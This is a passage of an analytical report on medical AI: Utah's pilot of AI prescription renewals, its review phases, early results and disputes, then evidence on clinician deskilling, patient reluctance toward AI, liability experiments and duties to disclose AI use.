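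The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed medicines. It then asks the patient what the medicine is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

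The software must pass a case to a doctor if the records show a different dose, the answers conflict or the case is complex. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The software is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

The agreement's list covers about 190 medicines, or 192 according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from *JAMA Health Forum*. Most treat long-term conditions:

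| Purpose | Examples from the original list |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure, cholesterol and heart disease | Amlodipine, lisinopril, atorvastatin, flecainide |
| Preventing blood clots | Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel |
| Diabetes, thyroid and bone disease | Metformin, levothyroxine, alendronate |
| Depression, anxiety, dementia and migraine | Sertraline, buspirone, donepezil, rizatriptan |
| Asthma, allergy, inflammation and pain | Albuterol, cetirizine, prednisone, ibuprofen |
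| Stomach and bowel problems | Omeprazole, famotidine, lactulose |
| Contraception, menopause and prostate disease | Norethindrone, estradiol, finasteride |
| Glaucoma | Latanoprost, dorzolamide |

The list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances, which include opioids and most drugs for attention deficit disorder. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a drug that needs periodic blood tests to be used safely, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic for which the same memo proposes a blood test.

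Human review is meant to shrink in three phases:

| Phase | Patients in the agreement | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | Everyone later | A sample of 5–10% each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Accounts of the first phase differ. Under the agreement, it covers the first 250 patients "processed through the system", but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the software handles that class alone. The second version is much stricter, because the list has at least nine classes and doctors would have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the software handled every class alone. Under the first version, the software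 could in principle renew blood thinners unsupervised after doctors had checked renewals only for 250 patients on blood pressure tablets.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had started, and in a letter of 20 April 2026 it asked for the service's immediate suspension. The 11 members who signed argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

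The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that outside medical specialists had reviewed the plan and that the software asks the same questions a doctor would. Its main argument is that the pilot was still in phase 1, so a doctor approved every renewal. The state also promised to share data with the board, but said the board is only advisory and should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

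A doctor's approval of every renewal is a better answer to the case for immediate suspension than to the board's underlying objection. It is a reason to think that patients were reasonably safe in April, but phase 3 is designed to do without it. The state replied that the software must first prove safe in phases 1 and 2. The agreement lists what Doctronic will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but does not set a figure that would count as safe.

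The May memo offers a stronger defence by comparing the service with how renewals happen in practice. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorisation. In the state, 22% of adults have no primary care provider, and some of them may go without medicine if they can't get a quick renewal. Much of ordinary medicine would not meet the board's standard if that standard is a full reassessment at every refill.

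The memo acknowledges that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while Doctronic's software has a conversation and a record of dispensed medicines but not necessarily the patient's laboratory results, blood pressure readings or discharge notes. The memo also acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term disease, which is what the service treats.

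The office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record, or a free video visit with a clinician, for renewal. It recommended that Doctronic only encourage these and record why patients decline, on the grounds that the riskiest medicines were already off the list and a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor. But in the same document it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and other drugs of its type from the list. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would go to a doctor. They would also need a doctor's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results. The software would no longer renew short courses of steroids. These changes are sensible, but the need for them weakens the claim that the original list had already dealt with the risk.

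Responsibility for harm is also unsettled. The agreement protects a doctor who has no direct contact with the patient from state discipline merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the system. But in its terms of service, the company denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the denial of liability and lifting the cap for renewals. Without those changes, a patient harmed by a renewal could find that nobody accepts responsibility for it, even though a doctor's name is on the prescription.

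### What the first results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The software proposed renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Software's decision | Doctor's judgement | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | Agreed | About 655 |
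| Renew (720) | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | About 65 |
| Escalate (280) | Agreed | About 193 |
| Escalate (280) | Thought escalation overcautious | About 87 |

If the software had been acting alone, the 65 patients in the second row would have received their medicine without the information that a doctor wanted. Most would probably have come to no harm. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, notes that Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported so far as posing no risk, a minor risk or a minor-to-moderate risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The 87 overcautious escalations took up doctors' time and delayed patients, but this kind of mistake is preferable in a new system.

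Later figures are less reassuring. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic gave the state for January to September, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. According to a summary in *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), on the physician's blog Nonalgorithmic, the software completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. The company has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, but the renewals that doctors reviewed included 13 with safety concerns in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the software.

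Even if the doctors had reviewed all 2,317 requests, the 13 safety concerns would amount to about one in 180, and the rate among renewals that the software proposed must be higher. A safety concern does not mean that a patient was injured, and the review may have stopped some of these prescriptions from going out. Still, one in 180 is a lot for a service that the company hopes to run without the review. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to examine the company's figures, which is better than relying on the company but less than a formal audit.

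The software completed about a quarter of requests, which also looks low compared with the 72% in the earlier figures. The two figures probably count different things, since a request can fail before any clinical decision, for instance if the software can't read the label. Doctors may still have been involved in the "completed" requests. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every refill, although the company expected to move to full automation soon.

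The original agreement ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list. The state has also approved more services. Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor checks the first 100 patients beforehand and the next 400 afterwards. Nolla met the licensing board before it launched, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. August AI will renew existing prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and its checks include one for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

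### How much 250 cases can prove

Suppose that doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a rare error may simply not have occurred yet. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that all 250 are free of serious errors is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 250 times. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

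(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 250 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so 250 × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/250, or 1.2%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

| Reviewed cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
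|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A rate of 1.2% would mean 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals, which few people would accept for a blood thinner. The first two phases together cover 1,250 patients, which is considerably better, but if each patient had one renewal and no serious errors were found, the true rate could still be about one in 417.

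The rule also assumes that the reviewed cases are typical of later ones, but early users may be younger or more comfortable with technology than later patients. It also pools all the medicines. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 cases average little more than one each, so an error specific to one drug could easily go unseen. Finally, the rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a serious error rate of about 2.4%.

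### Why agreement is not safety

High agreement is easy to achieve when most decisions are the same. If 98% of renewal requests were safe to approve, a program that approved every request would agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time but miss every dangerous case. Doctronic's application to the state relied on this kind of figure. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations co-written by the company's two founders, the software's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Those patients also had new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about renewing a heart drug after two years.

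Doctors and software can also make the same mistake. In Utah, the doctors judged each proposed renewal using the information the software had gathered. If a patient did not mention that their kidneys had begun to fail, the software and the doctor might both approve the same unsafe dose, and the case would count as agreement. A *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Jaiswal and colleagues, which Nonalgorithmic quotes, makes this point about escalation: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Reviewers who see the software's proposal first may also be inclined to accept it, as many physicians in the vignette experiments were.

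Disagreement with a doctor does not prove that the software is dangerous either. A doctor who asks for a laboratory result may be more cautious than the case requires, and the software may be right to renew the prescription. Agreement rates can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

To find out, Utah would have to follow the patients. For each medicine, it could compare AI renewals with ordinary ones by counting how many patients later have a serious bleed, a fall in kidney function or an emergency admission, and how many run out of tablets, since patients who stop taking their medicine can also come to harm. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track adherence and safety outcomes. Three months after launch, the state had no robust evidence of benefits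 and had put off most of those measurements until later phases. Utah could get an earlier warning by having a second set of reviewers assess the cases with full medical records, without knowing what the software had decided. MASAI's count of interval cancers worked because it did not depend on how the radiologists or the software had read the images.

### Whether clinicians lose their skill

Using software can also change how well clinicians work without it. That would matter to any service that sends its hardest cases to a human or needs people to take over when the system fails.

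In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change. Four centres in Poland had begun using AI that highlights possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The centres still performed some examinations without the AI, so the researchers could compare 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after.

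Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The data are compatible with a true fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of basic training is unlikely to explain the fall. A lasting fall of that size would be serious, because Corley and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, found that each additional percentage point in an endoscopist's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of a later bowel cancer.

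But the study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the staff may have been busier. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the later period, which is below their unassisted rate before they had the software. If the software helps at all, something other than lost skill probably caused part of the fall.

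Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The endoscopists may instead have grown used to the software's help and become less attentive on days without it, which might be easier to reverse. A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to several months with or without AI and then test both groups without it, preferably in more than one country.

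Before that study is done, a hospital can keep some sessions free of software, as the Polish centres did, and track each clinician's results in them. It should start tracking several months before the software arrives to get a baseline. If detection falls in those sessions but not at a similar clinic without the software, the hospital should plan for weaker human backup before giving the machine more cases.

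## Why some patients resist machine results, and how much that should count

A hospital may have good evidence that software can safely decide some cases and still find that patients don't want it to. Their reluctance matters in practice because a screening test can't help anyone who refuses it. Surveys suggest that many Americans are uneasy about medical AI, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

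Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Of these, 72% said it was "extremely" or "very" important that a doctor or other provider tell them if they are using AI in their care. About 80% wanted to know if AI analysed their scans, made a diagnosis or explained their lab results, and more than half wanted to know even if it only scheduled an appointment. The survey also found that 63% wanted more say over the use of AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

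A person can want to know about AI without objecting to it, so these answers measure a wish for information and control more than reluctance. Most respondents were also judging AI without having knowingly encountered it in their own care. Only 16% said a provider had used it, and 46% weren't sure.

Two other polls measured acceptance more directly. The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) surveyed 1,007 adults in January 2026. According to Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*, 42% were open to AI as part of their health care, down from 52% in 2024. In the poll reported in Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, most people said they would trust only a human provider, not an AI agent, with adjusting medicines, concerns about medication and emotional support. But that poll compared a human provider with an AI agent, and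 many patients will instead see a doctor who uses AI.

People seem less wary in practice. In the Ohio State survey, 51% had used AI to help make important health decisions without consulting a professional. That figure may be too high, because HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) describes a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 in which only a quarter reported using AI for health information. Using a chatbot isn't always a sign of trust either. Among recent users, 27% had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not afford one.

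A hospital would most like to know how many patients refuse the software when a real service offers it, but services seem to rarely publish this. In the American eye-screening trial, all the young people in the AI group had the AI examination, but they had already agreed to join a study of AI, so they were probably less wary than most. The people who sent more than 2,300 requests to Utah's prescription service had sought it out. Neither result shows how many ordinary patients would refuse if their own clinic started using software.

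Distrust can also do harm when patients don't refuse machine results. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes an experiment by Reis and colleagues (2026) in which people reported symptoms in a fictional triage case. Those who thought they were dealing with an AI tool gave poorer reports than those who thought they were dealing with a doctor. The effect was moderate, but it means a program could do worse with real patients than in tests that give it complete information.

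### Why people prefer a doctor

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human judgement to a machine's even when the machine is at least as accurate. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports a series of experiments on this aversion. People were less likely to use a health service if software provided it, and they wanted to pay less for it. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", a concern that a machine will overlook what is particular to the patient.

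They tested this explanation. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted the software more. The concern no longer made people resist when the researchers described the AI care as personalised, when participants were choosing for somebody else, or when the software only supported a doctor's decision. These results are good evidence that the concern is a cause of resistance. The concern also has some basis, since software can miss a decisive fact that is absent from its data, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. But people are wrong to assume that a doctor will usually do better.

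Patients may prefer doctors partly because they think they understand doctors' decisions better than they do. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021, *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*) ran five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants found algorithms hard to understand, but they also overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions.

A poster on this work by Cadario (2020) gives ratings on a seven-point scale. People rated their understanding at 5.31 for a human provider and 4.20 for AI, and their willingness to use each at 5.18 and 4.61. After a brief intervention to improve understanding, both gaps almost vanished, with understanding at 5.79 for a human provider and 5.71 for AI, and willingness at 5.32 and 5.31. But people were rating how well they felt they understood the software, and a clear explanation might make them just as willing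 to use an inaccurate program.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people the same medical advice but varied its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought it came from AI, whether alone or working with a doctor. They were also less willing to follow it, according to MDLinx's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice* (2024).

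In a later study by the same group, 1,276 US adults saw made-up advertisements for doctors. Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings* reports that they rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than doctors whose advertisements did not mention it. Ratings were lower even when the doctors used AI only for administration, and a fear that software will misjudge an unusual patient can hardly explain that.

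These results seem to conflict with Longoni's finding that people accept software that supports a doctor. But the experiments measured different things, and a patient might willingly see a doctor who uses AI while thinking a little less of the advice. The penalty for mentioning AI may also shrink if most patients come to assume every doctor uses it.

Other objections are about what happens when the software is wrong. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of studies of patients' views, found widespread worry about who would be responsible for an error. One patient said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool." Patients also wanted a way to challenge and correct a machine's conclusion. Evidence that the software is accurate doesn't address either concern.

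### When people choose the machine

Most of Longoni's experiments did not let people choose a machine that was clearly better than the human, but three did, covering skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined those three in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*. When the software performed better, people on average preferred it, with mean ratings from 4.64 to 5.97 on a scale where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the software.

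In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. In their view, people weigh the type of provider against performance and price. They may choose a better machine, but they give its advantage less weight than the same advantage in a human.

This reply is convincing, but the researchers had been less cautious when they presented the work to doctors. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?*, they wrote that patients preferred a human even at greater risk of a wrong diagnosis or a surgical complication. That was not the typical response, though some participants may well have had that preference, since an average of 4.64 leaves room for a sizeable minority.

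In another of their experiments, people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human affected their choices slightly more than accuracy did, but accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%. Accuracy would probably have mattered most if the worst provider had been right half the time.

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* found that, in a hypothetical choice, 52.9% of Americans chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. When the doctor told them that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by 48%, enough to raise a 45% share to about 55%. The odds also rose by 25% when the doctor presented the AI clinic as the usual option and the nurse had already found appointments there. A hospital can therefore change how many patients accept software without telling them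 anything about its quality.

People can also trust software too much. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes MIT research in which non-experts deferred to a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught more of its errors. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* cites studies in which lay people welcomed an algorithm's advice on medical questions that seemed objective. Patients might therefore accept a machine's measurement more readily than its judgement about how to live with an illness.

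It is less clear how much the seriousness of the illness matters. The American Marketing Association's *Patients trust AI more when the news is bad* summarises the nearest evidence, a set of experiments on good and bad results. The tendency to trust AI more when the news is bad was stronger in people who were anxious about their health. This could be a problem for autonomous reporting of normal X-rays, because patients may be least inclined to believe a machine that tells them they are well.

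Reluctance also depends on what people think of the health system. Scimex's *Most patients don't trust that AI will be used safely* describes a 2023 survey of about 2,000 Americans in which people who trusted the system more were also more likely to trust its use of AI. Malcom's *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* reports that 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Some apparent algorithm aversion may therefore be distrust of hospitals, which explaining the software is unlikely to resolve.

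In Pew's survey, views on AI in medicine also differed by race, though these differences don't show who would refuse it. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know about AI in diagnosis, scans and lab results. They were also the most likely to think they had little or no say over its use, at 60%, compared with 43% of Black adults and 40% of Hispanic adults.

### Whom people blame when a patient comes to harm

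*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how the public reacts when a hospital's care injures a patient. In the first of two experiments, 299 people, nearly all British, read that the injury was caused by AI alone, a doctor alone, or the two working together. On average, they rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.80 for AI alone, 5.10 for the two together and 4.67 for the doctor alone.

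The second experiment, with 602 people, varied how much the doctor did. Higher ratings are worse for the hospital:

| Who made the decision | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of a complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor reviews its output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
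| Doctor makes an independent assessment and takes account of the AI | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Limited oversight by a doctor did not reduce blame. Reviewing the AI's output afterwards, which is what many hospitals mean by a human in the loop, reduced it so little that the difference could be due to chance. An independent assessment clearly reduced both blame and the likelihood of a complaint, but its effect on legal action was less certain.

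Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works, suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is good advice only if the doctors make their own assessments. A hospital that described a two-second check as collaboration might escape some blame, but its patients would be no safer.

The results are also a poor reason to avoid software that makes fewer errors. Participants judged a single injury and did not have to consider how many others the software might have prevented. If the software halved injuries, a hospital could receive fewer complaints even though each injury was more likely to lead to one.

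### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with the software

People who are wary of medical AI may still blame a doctor for ignoring it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to judge a malpractice case about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Software recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

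Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
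|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, jurors scored doctors 1.22 points higher for agreeing with the software, whichever dose they gave, but only 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose. They were harder on doctors who went against the software, even though legal scholars had feared that doctors would be afraid to follow unusual advice from AI. In 2023, US adults scored doctors only 0.42 points higher for agreeing with the software. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the pattern held, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size. Changes in the sample or the wording may explain some of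 the drop.

The effect also appears in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

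Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the software was wrong. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, only a third of those told how often the AI's negative results are wrong sided with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants given error rates were also more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

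The same research group, with Michael Bruno of Penn State, then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) gives the results for 282 participants. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it alone first and again after seeing the flag, 53% did. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions.

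Reading twice takes time, and it may not help patients as much as it helps the radiologist's legal defence. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did not clearly do better when they answered before seeing the machine's output.

These are hypothetical cases, without the cross-examination and competing experts of a real trial. But if real juries behave the same way, they will give doctors a reason to follow software against their own judgement. Patients could then have biopsies that their doctors thought unnecessary, and a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's errors would catch fewer than it expected. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says radiologists already face pressure not to disagree with AI.

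### How much reluctance should count

If many patients object to a tool, the hospital could keep the decision with clinicians for everyone. This is easiest to justify when the tool and the clinicians are about equally accurate, as they were in most of Longoni's experiments. Patients then lose little by having a clinician decide, unless clinicians are so scarce that everyone has to wait.

Withdrawing the software because some patients dislike it is much harder to justify when it finds more disease. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes need an eye check and 240 have damage that needs attention. In the trials described earlier, the software detected 87% of such cases, and 64% of the patients it referred then saw a specialist. With an ordinary referral, only 22% of patients had an eye examination. At those rates, about 134 of the 240 would reach a specialist through the software and about 53 without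 it. Even if half the patients refused the software and got an ordinary referral instead, the total would be about 93. These estimates are rough because they combine results from adults and young people, but withdrawing the software would clearly harm many patients who don't object to it.

Reluctance deserves more weight when it makes the tool work less well. An X-ray program analyzes the same image whatever the patient thinks of it, but a program that takes a medical history depends on what the patient is willing to tell it. If patients describe their symptoms poorly to a machine, the hospital should compare the program with a doctor under those conditions, and the doctor may do better.

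Another answer is to let each patient choose a human. Utah's prescription service lets patients ask for a doctor at any point. This respects people who care about having someone to hold responsible, without imposing their preference on anyone else. But a patient who declines a more accurate tool takes on a risk that depends on how likely they are to be ill. Suppose a clinician misses 20% of tumours and the software misses 10%. For someone with a 1% chance of having a tumour, choosing the clinician adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a missed tumour. For a smoker with a 20% chance, it adds a one-in-50 chance. Choosing the clinician could therefore be reasonable for the first patient but very risky for the second.

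The effect of human review also depends on what the clinician does. Patients lose whatever accuracy the software adds if the clinician works without it, but may keep most of that accuracy if the clinician checks its output. Careless or overconfident checking, however, can make the result worse. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure often makes such review merely symbolic. A hospital that can offer only a cursory check should not present it to patients as a real alternative.

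Requests for a human reading also affect other patients, because they take up radiologists' time. In the silent trial at five NHS sites, the software classed about one film in five as normal, and those are the films a hospital might let it report alone. If 53% of patients asked for a human, as in the American experiment, the software would spare radiologists only about one film in eleven. Where patients already wait weeks for a report, the hospital might reasonably tell those who want a radiologist that they will have to wait longer.

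The third answer is to give patients better information, and experiments suggest that this works. Many people choose software when they learn that it is more accurate, and a brief explanation removed most of the reluctance in Cadario's work. Information is also the cheapest response, and it leaves the tool available to everyone. But some methods that persuade patients don't help them judge whether a program is good. An explanation can lead patients to trust a poor program, and so can a nurse who has already found them an appointment.

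To be fair to patients, the hospital would have to tell them how often the software is wrong, how that compares with the clinician they would otherwise see, and whether the software has been accurate for people like them. A Black patient who has heard about the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs has good reason to ask whether this software is accurate for Black patients. If the hospital can't answer, the patient's reluctance is reasonable, and the hospital should test the software before trying to change the patient's mind.

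Reluctance that comes from a mistake about accuracy should count for less than reluctance that remains once the patient is well informed. The hospital should inform patients first, and offer a real option of human review where this wouldn't seriously delay other people's care. Some patients will understand the added risk and still want a person to read their scan. They are entitled to make that choice, just as they may refuse a treatment their doctor thinks would help.

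## Explaining to patients and staff who decided what

Patients can only make good use of a right to a human reading if they know whether a human has already read their film. A hospital could tell a patient that it used software, how it divided the work between the software and its clinicians, or why the software produced its result. The first two are disclosure, and the third is explanation.

Suppose the smoker's X-ray comes back normal, and the hospital tells him that it uses AI to help read X-rays. That would be true if a radiologist had studied the film and then checked the software's score, if a radiologist had signed a machine-written draft after a few seconds, or if only software had read the film so far. A picture of the areas that influenced the software wouldn't help him tell these apart, because it would look the same in all three cases. To know who decided, he needs to hear something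 like "Software classed your X-ray as normal, and no radiologist has looked at it."

A statement about the software's role also has to make clear when the physician does the reading. If the Singapore clinic told patients only that a radiologist reads every film, that would be accurate but mislead anyone who had gone home before the reading.

Staff need the same information as patients. A family doctor who knows that no radiologist has read a "normal" film may be quicker to order a CT scan for a smoker who is losing weight. Pharmacists in Utah can ask a doctor to check a prescription renewal because they know it came from an AI. Kusterbeck, who writes about medical ethics, reports the view that doctors must know what a tool contributed to a patient's care and be able to explain it clearly, though how far they have a duty to do so is unsettled.

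### Whether doctors have a duty to tell patients

In many US states, a doctor must disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept a treatment. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen applied this standard to AI and concluded that a doctor is probably not liable for failing to mention software that helped form a recommendation. Doctors also rely on textbooks and colleagues' advice, and nobody expects them to list these for each patient.

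Cohen allowed for possible exceptions, such as when the patient asks about AI, when the software plays an unusually large part in the decision, or when the hospital uses it to save money. The legal scholar Sara Gerke reached a similar view of the current law in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), but noted that there are few court cases on the question. So even on a sceptical reading of the law, a doctor may have to mention the software, depending on its role.

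Michelle Mello and her colleagues at Stanford think the case for disclosure is stronger. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes their evidence from recent surveys, in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. But wanting to know about a tool doesn't mean a patient would refuse care because of it. Mello and her colleagues themselves note that doctors seldom discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers with patients, even though these affect treatment.

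The philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejects a general duty of disclosure in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2024). He is not convinced by arguments based on the risks of the software, patients' rights, their autonomy, or the importance of the information to their decisions. He also warns that mandatory disclosure could harm patients by letting hospitals and software makers avoid accountability when something goes wrong, on the grounds that the patient had been warned.

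Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes "front-door consent", in which patients must accept a stack of forms or go without care at that clinic. Patients rarely read or understand these forms, so a line about AI buried in them would protect the hospital more than the patient.

Hatherley's warning is most convincing for notices that mention AI and nothing else. A notice that names the person responsible for the decision would make accountability harder to avoid, if it is accurate. If a hospital told patients that "your doctor makes the final decision" but gave the doctor no time to make it, the notice would help create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

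According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues caution that telling patients about every AI tool is impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust. They would base disclosure on the risk of harm and on whether the patient can act on the information. Under this approach, a hospital might say nothing about a program that edits the wording of reports, but tell patients about one that recommends surgery.

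The second of these tests is weak because what a patient can do depends partly on what the hospital offers, so a hospital with no human alternative could use that as a reason not to tell patients. Patients can often act in other ways, such as by getting a second opinion or mentioning a symptom again. The framework also covers only tools with human oversight, because autonomous use is still rare. Both tests would favour disclosure more strongly in autonomous use, because no clinician is there to catch errors and the patient may want to ask for one.

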